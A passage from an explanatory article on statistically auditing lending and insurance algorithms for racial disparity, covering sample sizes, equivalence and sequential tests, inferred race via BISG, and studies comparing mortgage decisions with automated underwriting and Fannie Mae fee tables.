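Here p₁ and p₂ are the two denial rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. To distinguish denial rates of 10% and 25%, as in the invented example, the auditor needs 7.84 × 0.2775 / 0.0225, or about 97 applicants per group whom the rule approves. Distinguishing 10% from 12% requires about 3,800 per group, because the required number is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the rates. Since the rule approves only half of group B, the auditor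 would need about 7,700 applications from B to detect the smaller difference.

Small samples can even show a gap in the wrong direction. In one simulation by Zaccour and colleagues, the true gap between Black and white people was 7 percentage points. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 showed a gap in the opposite direction, as did 25% of samples of 500.

The invented lender's sample is big enough. The rule approved 400 people in group A and 200 in group B, and the model denied 15% of them overall. Dividing the difference by its standard error, which is the typical size of its random error, gives:

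z = (0.25 − 0.10) / √[0.15 × 0.85 × (1/400 + 1/200)] = 0.15 / 0.0309 ≈ 4.9

Anything above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If the model really denied both groups at the same rate, a difference this large would turn up about once in a million samples.

That all but rules out chance, but not the other explanations. Suppose the model had denied all 48 people (16 in group A and 32 in group B) who pass the original rule but fail the amended one, which also requires savings. Among people who pass the amended rule, the model would then have denied 24 of 384 in group A (6.3%) and 18 of 168 in group B (10.7%), and z falls to 1.8. Accounting for one missing variable makes the difference statistically insignificant. A larger sample would not have revealed this, because it would only have measured the same unexplained difference more precisely.

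### Showing that a gap is small

The groups still differ by 4.5 points, and reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 610 people in each group. The audit had 384 in one and 168 in the other, so its finding of no significant difference doesn't show that the model is fair, though the lender may now say it does.

Huang and Hooker (2026) argue in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that auditors should instead use equivalence tests, which drug regulators have long used to decide whether two medicines work alike. Before looking at the data, the auditor sets a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap. The auditor then calculates a range of plausible values for the true gap, by convention a 90% confidence interval. The model passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the auditor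 needs more data.

With a tolerance of 5 points, the invented lender fails under the original rule because the interval runs from 9.4 to 20.6 points. Under the amended rule, the result is inconclusive because the interval runs from about 0 to 8.9 points. The lender would have passed under the amended rule with a tolerance of 10 points, so the auditor must not choose the tolerance after seeing the interval. Setting the tolerance means deciding how much disparity to permit, and that decision cannot be made by statistics alone.

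A lender that wants to pass needs enough data to prove its case. Huang and Hooker give a general sample-size formula, which for two denial rates becomes:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (tolerance − true gap)²

If the true rates are 10% and 12% and the tolerance is 5 points, an 80% chance of passing takes about 1,340 rule-approved applicants per group. With a tolerance of 3 points it takes about 12,100.

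Huang and Hooker tried the method on car insurance, using 31,382 quotes that 34 Illinois insurers gave for the same imaginary driver in 923 zip codes. They compared prices in zip codes where most residents were not white with prices in the others, adjusting for each zip code's average cost of claims and whether it was in Chicago. They set the tolerance at 5% of the average premium, about $18.50 a year, and also required the ratio between the groups' prices to stay within four-fifths. All 34 insurers failed, with estimated gaps of $34 to $158 a year. These gaps were averages for neighbourhoods, and adjusting for only two factors leaves plenty of room for omitted-variable bias, so Huang and Hooker offer the results as an illustration rather than as a judgment of any insurer.

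They also found a mistake in the way auditors usually calculate standard errors. The textbook formula for a regression assumes that each price contains some random noise. An insurer's software adds none, because the same driver at the same address always gets the same quote. The apparent noise is the part of the pricing formula that the auditor's simpler regression fails to capture, and it may be larger in some neighbourhoods than in others. A sandwich estimator, which allows for this, gave standard errors between 0.69 and 1.78 times the textbook ones, so the textbook formula overstated the uncertainty for some insurers and understated it for others.

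The mistake mattered most in a test for proxies, which checks whether a variable's effect on the price shrinks when race is added to the regression. Auditors usually treat the estimates with and without race as independent, although both come from the same prices, and this greatly exaggerates the uncertainty. None of the 34 insurers showed a significant change under the usual formula, but all 34 did under the corrected one. For 16 of them, the change was also larger than 10%, the minimum that Huang and Hooker had set for calling it important. Credit-pricing software is also deterministic, so an auditor of loan prices who relies on the usual formula could miss proxies too.

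### Stopping early

If each query costs money or the lender limits the number of queries, the auditor may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every batch raises the chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests use stopping rules designed for this repeated checking.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a test of whether the gap exceeds a tolerance of 5 points. After each query, the auditor compares how well the answers so far fit a gap above the tolerance with how well they fit a gap within it. The audit ends when the evidence for either is strong enough. If the evidence is still too weak after 4,000 queries, or when the records run out, the result is inconclusive.

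The experiments audited models that predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and compared men with women. Each audit ran 20 times. For a model with a gap of 9.2 points, the auditor needed an average of 2,349 queries when it could see only decisions, 2,157 when it could see scores, and 708 when it could see logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. For a model with a gap of 17.2 points, it needed 191 queries with decisions, 94 with scores and 77 with logits.

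The savings come with drawbacks. In the decisions-only audits of the 9.2-point model, 15 of the 20 runs found the violation and five were inconclusive, whereas a fixed sample of 4,000 found it every time. The audits of scores and logits compared average outputs, which can be the same for two groups with different approval rates. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not guarantee the error rates of their stopping rules, so a regulator could use the method to decide where to investigate further but should be cautious about basing a penalty on it.

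More access did not always help. Among people who did earn more than $50,000, one model had a gap of 7.5 points, but most of the decisions-only runs were inconclusive. Runs with access to scores or logits did no better. The equivalent test in lending would compare approval rates among people who would have repaid, which is harder still because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have.

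### When nobody recorded race

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows who belongs to which group. Outside the mortgage market the auditor usually does not, and often infers race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / the sum of the same product over all races

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a certain area is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The chance that someone with this surname in this area is Black is 0.5 × 4 / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true because relatives with the same surname often live near one another.

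In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) checked a version that also uses first names against the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. It labelled 81% of them correctly. But only 74% of the voters it labelled Black were Black, and it labelled almost a third of Black voters white.

Errors like these usually shrink the measured gap. Suppose 74% of the people the auditor puts in group B belong there, and 11% of those put in group A belong in B. If the true denial rates are 25% for B and 10% for A, the measured rates will be about 21% and 12%, and the measured gap falls from 15 points to 9.5. Detecting it then takes about 240 people per group instead of 97. Collecting more cases makes the auditor more likely to detect the gap but doesn't correct the error in its measured size.

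The errors can also inflate a gap, because they are not random. The method tends to assign people the most common race in their area, and *STRATA* (2025) notes that it often labels members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. If those people are also the most likely to be approved, leaving them out makes the minority look worse off than it is. Xin and colleagues saw this inflation when they matched their voters to average car insurance prices by zip code, age and sex. The gap between Black and white voters was $2.66 a month using reported race and $3.42 using inferred race, although mislabelling alone would have reduced it to $1.71.

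An ordinary margin of error will not reveal these problems. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) finds that accounting for the uncertainty in BISG's probabilities barely widens the margin, because the method's errors are mostly systematic.

Some auditors avoid labels and split each person between groups, so that someone with an 80% chance of belonging to B counts as 0.8 of a person in B and 0.2 in A. This can shrink the gap even more. Suppose a model denies 13% of applicants with a 20% chance of belonging to B, and 22% of an equal number with an 80% chance. Splitting them gives denial rates of 20.2% for B and 14.8% for A, a gap of 5.4 points. But the denial rate rises by 9 points as the probability of belonging to B rises by 60 points, so it should rise by 15 points as that probability goes from 0% to 100%. Extending the line to those endpoints recovers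 the true rates of 10% for A and 25% for B.

In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) prove that extending the line works if the probabilities are accurate and if surname and address have no further connection with approval once race is taken into account. Address can have such a connection because it is related to income and wealth, so they use surnames alone, with probabilities adjusted for applicants' incomes. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgages, this cut the typical error in the Black–white adverse impact ratio from 10.6 points to 2.2. They also report a case from real small-business lending in which splitting people by BISG probabilities gave an approval gap of 1.4 points and race estimates based on images gave 2.3.

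Another approach is to compare areas instead of labelling individuals by race. Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, related the credit scores of about 500,000 North Carolina consumers to the racial make-up of their zip codes. They used the make-up of both residents and mortgage applicants, since the people who seek credit in an area may differ from its residents as a whole. This approach avoids mislabelling people, but a difference between areas need not be a difference between individuals.

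The cleanest solution is to get reported race from someone other than the lender. Xin and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries, which would hold the data and run the tests without revealing anyone's race to the company under audit. Until such intermediaries exist, an auditor who relies on inferred race should at least test the inference method on mortgage applicants, whose reported race is on record, and publish the gap as estimated by more than one method.

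### Checking the audit against live decisions

An audit is of little use if the auditor tested a different model from the one the lender used on applicants. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues proved in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) that an auditor cannot use reference data the lender knows beforehand to certify that the lender's answers to the auditor match its live decisions.

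The remedy is to check production records, the logs the lender's system made when it decided real applications. The auditor picks applications at random after the lender has decided them, and compares each logged decision with the letter the applicant received and, for approvals, with the loan the lender paid out. The auditor then runs the stored inputs through the model supplied for the audit. For this to work, the log must record the time of each decision and the model version that made it.

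The sample does not need to be large. If 1% of live decisions differed from the audited model's, the chance of drawing 300 at random and finding no mismatches would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no mismatches in a sample of 300 is therefore fairly strong evidence that fewer than 1% differ, as long as the lender could not influence which records the auditor drew.

The rule can be public, but the auditor should also withhold some reference cases so that the lender does not know in advance every application on which the model will be compared with the rule. Applicants can supply some of the withheld cases by giving the auditor their files and decision letters, which the auditor can check against the lender's answers without relying on the lender's logs.

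## What did comparison with government underwriting software find?

US mortgage lending supplies much of the data that auditors lack elsewhere. Lenders record applicants' race and, before making a decision, usually run the application through an outside rule, the automated underwriting system (AUS) of a government-backed programme. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) compared lenders' decisions with AUS recommendations on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 to estimate how much of the racial difference in denials came from disparate treatment. Lenders denied Black applicants about 9 percentage points more often than white applicants, and recorded risk factors accounted for all but 2 of those points.

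The three economists worked within the Federal Reserve System and had the confidential version of the records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Since 2018 these records have included the AUS recommendation and the applicant's credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value). The study covers 30-year fixed-rate loans of ordinary size to buy or refinance a home the borrower lives in.

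### How the software works

Three automated underwriting systems (AUS) handle most applications. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders, each have one, as does the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to people with small down payments or low credit scores. Each system estimates the risk of default with a statistical model and checks whether the loan meets the programme's conditions, such as its maximum size. Bhutta and colleagues counted an application as an AUS denial unless it passed on both risk and conditions.

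Fannie Mae publishes the factors its system uses. From the credit report, these include the length of the applicant's credit history, missed payments, the share of available credit in use, and foreclosures, among other things. From the application, they are the down payment, cash reserves, debt-to-income ratio, property type, and whether there is a co-borrower. The list does not include race, and fair lending rules also exclude stand-ins for race such as zip code. But Fannie Mae does not publish the formula. An outsider can read the recommendation but cannot recompute it, so the AUS is a less open reference than a rule of 660 and 43%.

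The lender's own underwriter makes the final decision after checking the documents, and may find that the applicant cannot prove her income or that the house is worth less than expected. The underwriter may also forgive a blemish the applicant can explain. Many lenders add overlays, even on loans the government guarantees, because they fear being sued or having a programme make them take back a bad loan.

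In these data, lenders denied about 7% of the applications that the AUS accepted and approved about 40% of those it did not. Roughly 580,000 denials and 230,000 approvals went against the rule, together 9% of all applications.

### From nine points to two

Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants, a gap of 9.1 percentage points using the unrounded rates. The two groups' applications differed considerably. On average, Black applicants had a credit score of 685 and wanted to borrow 91% of the home's value, compared with 726 and 83% for white applicants.

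The AUS would have denied 14% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. If lenders had followed every recommendation, they would have denied fewer people in both groups, but the gap would have been nearly as large as the actual one.

The lenders' departures from the AUS added only 0.6 points to the gap, by the arithmetic used earlier for the invented lender. This small figure is misleading because Black applicants had more departures of both kinds, and the extra approvals nearly cancel the extra denials. The rounded rates imply that lenders denied about 9.5% of all Black applicants and 5.5% of white applicants against the AUS's recommendation, and approved about 5.5% and 2.5% against it. Black applicants received more of these approvals largely because they failed the AUS nearly three times as often, so lenders had more negative recommendations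 to overturn. Among applicants the AUS accepted, the lenders' denial rate was 5 points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants.

Bhutta and colleagues therefore used regression to compare applicants who had received the same recommendation, and then added the other risk factors to the regression. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with white applicants as the comparison group.

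| Gap in denial rates | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders, unadjusted | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Lenders, adjusted for the AUS recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lenders, adjusted for all recorded factors as well | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| AUS, unadjusted | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| AUS, adjusted for recorded factors | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

For the third row, they sorted applicants into narrow bands, most of them 10 points wide for credit scores and one percentage point wide for debt-to-income ratios between 30% and 60%. The regression gives each combination of credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio its own expected denial rate. It also adjusts for income, loan amount, any co-applicant, the county and month, and the lender. Because it adjusts for the lender, the 2-point gap is between applicants to the same lender. It excludes any difference that arises because Black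 applicants tend to use lenders that deny more people of every race.

The AUS recommendation accounts for 4.8 points of the 9.1-point gap when it is added first. When the other factors are added first, they reduce the gap to 2.4 points, and the recommendation then removes only 0.4 more, since it mostly summarises the same information. Credit scores matter far more to an auditor than the AUS result does. In a wider sample that included applications with no AUS result, the raw gap was 11.6 points, and controlling for the fields that HMDA contained before 2018 reduced it only to 8.4. Adding credit scores reduced it to 5.0.

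For Asian applicants, by contrast, the gap in denial rates with white applicants grew when the economists adjusted for the AUS recommendation. Asian applicants had the highest average credit score of the four groups, 738, and the AUS denied them slightly less often than white applicants, but lenders denied them more often. An auditor who looked only at the raw gap of 1.2 percentage points would have underestimated the disparity.

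A residual gap of 2 percentage points is small compared with the original 9, but it applies to about 676,000 applications from Black applicants. If disparate treatment caused the whole gap, lenders would have wrongly denied about 13,500 of those applications in two years.

### What might the records leave out?

The residual gap measures disparate treatment only if the regression includes every legitimate reason for denial. HMDA records lack several, such as the applicant's cash reserves and time in her current job. If Black applicants are weaker on these missing factors, the estimated effect of race will include the effect of those factors (omitted-variable bias).

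Bhutta and colleagues looked for such factors by running the same kind of regression on the AUS's recommendations. The software has no information about race or neighbourhood, so if Black and white applicants with the same recorded characteristics get different recommendations, the cause must be something in its inputs that the HMDA records lack. The unexplained gap was 1.5 points. An auditor who found the same gap in a lender's decisions might well suspect discrimination, even though a system that does not use race produced it here.

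The lenders' 2-point gap already adjusts for the AUS recommendation, so subtracting the 1.5 points from it would not show that half a point of discrimination remains. A factor missing from the data can add to the lenders' gap only if lenders treat it differently from the AUS or the AUS ignores it. Suppose the AUS accepts applicants with two months of reserves but a lender requires six. Two applicants have identical HMDA records and both pass the AUS, but one has three months of reserves and the other has eight. The lender denies the first. If Black applicants are more often in her position, the lender will have a residual gap even though it holds everyone to the same standard.

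Consistent with this explanation, both the unexplained AUS gap and the lenders' residual gap for Black applicants are widest at low credit scores. The test depends on the software having no access to race, which is a fairly secure assumption. Interpreting the 1.5 points as a difference in risk also requires assuming that the missing factors predict default and are not merely proxies for race. Fannie Mae describes its variables as predictive of missed payments in all groups, but the regression does not test this.

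The test is little help for Hispanic and Asian applicants. Their unexplained AUS gaps are close to zero, so any missing factor is probably one that the AUS doesn't use. Problems with documents could be such a factor, since lenders often attributed the residual denials in these groups to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. But lenders choose which reason to report, and an application may be incomplete because the lender gave the applicant less help. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, 21% said that processing delays had forced them to redo paperwork. Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to say so than similar white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers were about 3 points more likely. Asian borrowers were not significantly more likely.

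### Strict lenders and lenient lenders

The economists' other test compares lenders. If one lender ignores cash reserves and another requires six months' worth from everyone, the second will deny more white applicants with a given credit score and debt. If Black applicants have smaller reserves, it will deny even more of them, leaving a larger residual gap. So if missing factors explain residual gaps, lenders that are stricter with white applicants should have larger gaps.

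Bhutta and colleagues checked this for the 100 largest lenders. They defined a lender's strictness as how much more often than average it denied white applicants with the same recorded characteristics, and estimated each lender's residual gaps separately. They let the effects of credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio vary by lender, so that a strict policy on those three could not produce the result. Stricter lenders tended to have larger residual gaps, with correlations of 0.65 for Asian applicants, 0.63 for Black applicants and 0.5 for Hispanic applicants. The Black–white residual gap averaged 0.7 points in the most lenient third of lenders and 3.8 points in the strictest third.

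This interpretation assumes that strict lenders have stricter policies, not just riskier applicants, and the data support that. Among both White and Black applicants, those who applied to the strictest third of lenders had slightly higher credit scores and borrowed a smaller share of the home's value than those who applied to the most lenient third. The AUS also didn't deny applicants to strict lenders more often than expected, as it would have if those applicants had been riskier in ways that HMDA doesn't record.

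The measure of strictness also assumes that a lender that is strict with typical white applicants is strict with typical Black applicants, who have lower credit scores and incomes. The economists recalculated it using only applicants with scores below 739 and incomes below $121,000, and then using only Black applicants. Both results closely matched the original.

Even if both assumptions hold, bias could produce the same correlation, because the same proportional bias creates a bigger gap in percentage points at a lender that denies more people. The average lender denied 8% of white applicants, so the strictness estimates put the rate at roughly 4.5% in the lenient third and 17.6% in the strict third. If bias raised Black applicants' chance of denial by a fifth at every lender, the gaps would be about 0.9 and 3.5 points, close to the 0.7 and 3.8 that the study found. The AUS test provides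 separate evidence of missing factors, but mainly for Black applicants.

Bhutta and colleagues also tested whether gaps were larger where they would expect more prejudice. Online lenders, whose applicants have less contact with staff, had a Black–white residual gap of nearly 4 points, about twice that of other lenders. Gaps were no larger where a few lenders dominated the local market and could better afford to indulge a prejudice. They were slightly larger in areas with more racially charged internet searches, but so were the unexplained gaps in the AUS's recommendations, which local attitudes cannot influence directly. None of this is clear evidence of prejudice by loan officers. The online result is also little evidence for or against bias built into a lender's own software.

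### The Boston study

The study's main point of comparison is *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992), which is nearly 30 years older. In 1991, newly released HMDA data showed that lenders had denied Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. Lenders objected that the data left out credit histories, debts and loan-to-value ratios. To test that objection for the 1992 paper, the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked 131 lenders for 38 additional facts about each Black and Hispanic applicant in 1990 and about a random sample of white applicants. The final sample had just over 700 minority applicants and 2,300 white applicants.

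The additional facts explained more than half the gap. In the version published in 1996, the gap fell from 18 percentage points to just over 8, according to a summary by the Boston Fed (2020). Lenders denied 28% of the minority applicants, and would have denied 20% of white applicants with the same characteristics. The 1992 version put the rates at 17% for minority applicants and 11% for white applicants, but it used the characteristics of white applicants, who had stronger applications on average.

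Most of the difference arose among imperfect applications. Minority applicants with unblemished credentials had a 97% chance of approval, but fewer than a fifth of all borrowers had such credentials. Underwriters had wide discretion over the rest, and Munnell and colleagues concluded that underwriters seemed more willing to overlook flaws in white applicants' credentials.

Critics claimed that the study omitted many variables and contained many data errors. Browne and Tootell, two members of the Boston team, replied in 1995 that many of the variables were already in the study's alternative regressions and that many of the supposed errors were only unusual cases. One critic had counted approvals of applicants whose debts exceeded their assets as errors. Another had reclassified some denials as approvals, including cases in which the applicant had turned down the lender's counteroffer. Using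 that critic's altered data reduced the estimated effect of race only slightly.

The most instructive dispute was over a survey question that asked lenders whether each applicant's credit history had met their guidelines. Adding the answers to the regression cut the estimated effect of race by about a quarter, though the effect remained statistically significant. Browne and Tootell argued that the answers should not be in the regression. Lenders had filled in the survey knowing whom they had denied, and had marked some rejected applicants as failing the credit guidelines although their records showed almost no credit problems. Adjusting for the answers therefore partly explained the decision by the decision itself. This problem, called included-variable bias, can arise whenever an auditor accepts a lender's own judgement as a risk factor. Another disputed question, whether the application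 contained information the lender could not verify, made little difference in 1990. It resembles the reason lenders in the newer study often gave for residual denials of Hispanic and Asian applicants.

Economists disagreed about the outcome. Harrison (1998), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, blamed the result on invalid statistical methods and found no significant evidence of discrimination in the same data. Ladd (1998), in *Evidence on Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, thought the data made it "quite clear that lenders discriminate". In a review for the US housing department, *What We Know About Mortgage Lending Discrimination in America*, Turner, Yinger and colleagues (1999) reanalysed the data and found that the critics' objections did not account for the gap.

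If the Boston estimate is roughly right, the residual gap has shrunk a great deal. The Boston study covered only home-purchase loans without government insurance in one city, and it combined Black and Hispanic applicants, but the newer estimates for comparable loans are also small. The Black–white residual gap in 2018 and 2019 was 2.3 percentage points in the Northeast, and 1.5 points nationally for purchase loans of the kind that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy. The gap has also shrunk in relative terms, so lower denial rates don't fully explain the decline. In Boston, lenders denied minority applicants 1.4 times as often as comparable white applicants. The newer figures imply a ratio of about 1.1 for Black applicants (18% against 16%).

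Bhutta and colleagues attribute the decline to better compliance with fair lending law. Automated underwriting, which spread widely between the two studies, may have helped by leaving less to an underwriter's discretion. The study does not measure how much each contributed.

### Overlays, the software and people who never applied

The newer study is strong evidence that disparate treatment in approval decisions now has a small effect on average. The October 2022 version by Bhutta and colleagues concluded that differential treatment had played "a limited role" in recent denial gaps. The published article states more cautiously that this role is more limited than earlier research suggested. A small average effect also does not rule out disparate treatment by particular lenders. For each of the three minority groups, at least ten of the 100 largest lenders had an estimated residual gap of 4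 points or more. Strict policies may explain some of those gaps, but a supervisor would have good reason to examine those lenders' files.

The study provides much less evidence about disparate impact. When the economists controlled for credit scores, debts and the other factors as well as the AUS recommendation, the Black–white gap fell from 4.3 points to 2. Part of that reduction reflects overlays. If a lender requires a score of 680 for a loan that the AUS would accept at 640, and applies the requirement to everyone, it treats applicants alike, so adjusting for credit score is correct in a test for disparate treatment. But an auditor looking for disparate impact would want to know whether the lender needs the 680 requirement, and adjusting for credit score hides the disparity that the requirement creates.

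Some evidence suggests that overlays reduce risk. Among the 48 lenders whose government-backed loans the economists could trace, stricter lenders had fewer borrowers who fell at least 60 days behind within a year. The relationship was weaker but remained among loans with similar scores, debts and loan-to-value ratios. The data did not link repayment records to borrowers' race, so they cannot show whether overlays predicted risk equally well for each racial group. Bhutta and colleagues add that stricter standards may not be entirely justified when the government bears most of the credit risk.

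The comparison also does not test whether the AUS itself is fair. Its recommendations alone would produce a gap of 8.5 points, and its inputs, including credit scores, may be an unfair basis for lending even though they exclude race. The AUS depends on the information that lenders enter. If a lender understated a Black applicant's income, the AUS might recommend denial, and the lender would appear to have followed a neutral recommendation. The economists checked for this by comparing the incomes that borrowers reported in a survey with the incomes that lenders had used. Black borrowers were no more likely than similar white borrowers to report a higher income than the lender had used, and Hispanic and Asian borrowers were less likely. The survey covered only people who got a mortgage, so it could have missed cases in which an understated income led to a denial.

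HMDA records begin with a formal application, and the study excludes applications that people withdrew or never completed. If a lender discouraged Black customers at the first phone call, that would not show up in the denial rates. Earlier evidence suggests that unequal treatment can begin before an application. Turner and colleagues reviewed paired tests, in which people of different races with matching credit histories and other traits approached the same lenders. In most of the cities tested, loan officers gave minority testers less time and information and quoted them higher interest rates.

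To test whether mortgage lenders discouraged people from applying, Bhutta and colleagues compared the number of applications with the number of credit checks lenders made in mid-2020. If lenders checked people's credit and then discouraged them from applying, there would be fewer applications per check. Black borrowers with low or middling scores had somewhat more applications per check than white borrowers with similar scores, while Hispanic borrowers had fewer. The credit checks covered only people who already had a mortgage, so the comparison cannot show how lenders treated first-time buyers.

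## What did comparison with a published mortgage fee table find?

The AUS helps a lender decide whether to make a loan, not what to charge for it. To check prices, auditors of US mortgages can use the table of fees that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge lenders. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) used the table to compare borrowers whose loans carried the same fee. It found that Black and Hispanic home buyers paid interest rates 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) higher than other buyers. Economists disagree about whether lenders overcharged these buyers.

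### How the table works

When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac buys a mortgage, it bundles the loan with similar ones, sells the bundle to investors and guarantees them against default. The lender pays a fee for this guarantee. Since March 2008 the fee has varied with the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, according to a table of 72 cells.

The fee is a one-off payment, but lenders usually recover it through the interest rate. Suppose the market rate before any charge for credit risk is 4%, the fee for a borrower's cell adds 0.25 percentage points, and the lender adds 0.1 points for itself. The lender then quotes 4.35%. If it quotes 4.45% to someone else in the same cell on the same day, the extra 0.1 points cannot come from the fee.

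Anyone can look up a fee in the table, whereas the AUS formula is secret. The table can serve as a reference even if it doesn't predict default accurately. If it understates the risk in some cell, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac bears the loss, and the lender still pays the published fee.

### The argument from the table

The argument that Bartlett and colleagues make has four premises:

1. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set the price of credit risk by credit score and loan-to-value ratio alone.
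2. A lender that pays this price no longer bears the credit risk.
3. Differences in interest rate within a cell, in the same month, therefore reflect something other than credit risk, such as the lender's pursuit of profit.
4. The law accepts only creditworthiness as a justification for a disparity between groups.

If all four are true, a racial gap in rates within a cell is unlawful disparate impact, even if it arises only because the lender charges more to people who are unlikely to shop around. (Not everyone accepts the fourth premise.)

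To measure the gap, Bartlett and colleagues linked HMDA records to data on loan terms, credit scores and property transactions. This gave them 3.58 million 30-year fixed-rate loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought between 2009 and 2015. They then fitted this regression:

rate = α × (1 if the borrower is Black or Hispanic, otherwise 0) + cell effect + month effect + error

α is the gap that remains after the cell effect accounts for the average rate in each of the 72 cells and the month effect accounts for changes in the market.

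Before any adjustment, Black and Hispanic home buyers paid 9.0 basis points more than everyone else. The cell and month accounted for only 1.1 basis points, which left the residual gap of 7.9. For refinancing, the residual gap was 3.6 basis points. On the sample's average loan of $234,000, a gap of 7.9 basis points costs about $185 a year.

The 2019 paper put the total cost to Black and Hispanic borrowers at $765 million a year. This figure extrapolates well beyond the loans in the study. It applies the two gaps to all $9.5 trillion of US mortgage debt, assuming that these borrowers owe 17.3% of it and that three-quarters of the debt comes from refinancing. The published version, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), gives a lower total of over $450 million. It also covers FHA loans, and finds that the disparities are largest in neighbourhoods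 with a high share of minority residents.

The result for fintech lenders, which take applications online and rely on algorithms, also changed. In the 2019 paper, their residual gaps were 5.3 basis points for purchases and 2.0 for refinancing, about 40% below the average for all lenders. In the 2022 article, their disparities on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were similar to those of other lenders, and were lower only on some FHA loans. Gaps evidently persist even without a loan officer. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that pricing software could learn to charge more to borrowers who shop around less, or in places where shopping around is less common.

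### Could borrowers have chosen the higher rates?

A mortgage's price depends on both its interest rate and its points, but the 2019 data did not include points. A borrower can pay discount points, each equal to 1% of the loan, to get a lower rate. She can also take negative points, which means the lender contributes to her closing costs in return for a higher rate.

Suppose a lender offers two borrowers in the same cell the same menu for a $200,000 loan: 4.25% with one point, 4.5% with no points, or 4.75% with one negative point. The first borrower has savings, pays $2,000 upfront and gets 4.25%. The second is short of cash, so she takes $2,000 from the lender and pays 4.75%. Her rate is 50 basis points higher than the first borrower's, but her upfront cost is $4,000 lower. She pays about $1,000 more interest in the first year, so she comes out behind if she keeps the loan for much more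 than four years. The regression would still show a 50-basis-point gap, although the lender treated both borrowers alike.

Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, argue that choices like these can explain gaps in rates. They studied FHA loans from 2014 and 2015 and could see the points paid on about 158,000 of them. After they adjusted for credit score, location, week, lender and other factors, Black borrowers paid about 3 basis points more in interest than white borrowers, but 0.08 fewer points, or $160 less on a $200,000 loan. When Bhutta and Hizmo plotted the average points paid at each interest rate, the lines for Black, Hispanic and white borrowers were almost identical.

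At 85 of the 100 largest lenders in the data, Black borrowers paid less than $250 more in points than white borrowers with the same interest rate, on a typical loan of $175,000. At three lenders, Black borrowers paid $500 to $900 more, but at a few others, white borrowers paid much more.

This is a serious objection to the 2019 paper, but it does not directly refute it, because FHA borrowers may differ from the borrowers Bartlett and colleagues studied. They are less wealthy on average and often need help with closing costs, so points may matter more to them. Bhutta and Hizmo also could not rule out that lenders steered minority borrowers towards high-rate loans, though they thought a difference in needs or preferences was more likely.

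Those loans were also more profitable, because investors pay more for a loan with a higher rate and lenders passed on only part of the extra money to borrowers as negative points. Lenders therefore earned about $130 more from a typical loan to a Black borrower. A lender can offer everyone the same menu and still make more money from a group that is short of cash, so equal menus alone do not rule out disparate impact.

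Bartlett and colleagues had anticipated the objection in 2019, but could test it only indirectly. They first looked at buyers who had borrowed exactly 80% of the home's value and had heavy debts, since these buyers probably had no cash left to buy points. The gap was 8.7 basis points, slightly larger than for all buyers. The gap also remained among borrowers whose loan-to-value ratio was not at the edge of a cell. These borrowers had little reason to take negative points, because they could have kept some cash by making a slightly smaller down payment without raising their fees.

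### Why adjusting for points is not enough

Zhang and Willen (2021) show in *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?* that an auditor who records the points and adjusts for them can still get the wrong answer, because the auditor sees only the option each borrower chose and not the other options on offer.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a lender's menu changes between Monday and Friday, and on each day one white and one Black borrower choose from that day's menu.

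| | Menu | White borrower's choice | Black borrower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4.5% with no points, or 4.25% with one | 4.25%, one point | 4.5%, no points |
| Friday | 4.5% with no points, or 4.375% with one | 4.5%, no points | 4.375%, one point |

The white borrowers buy a point only when it is good value. The Black borrower on Monday has no spare cash. The Black borrower on Friday has debts close to the lender's limit and needs the lower monthly payment that a point would bring in order to qualify.

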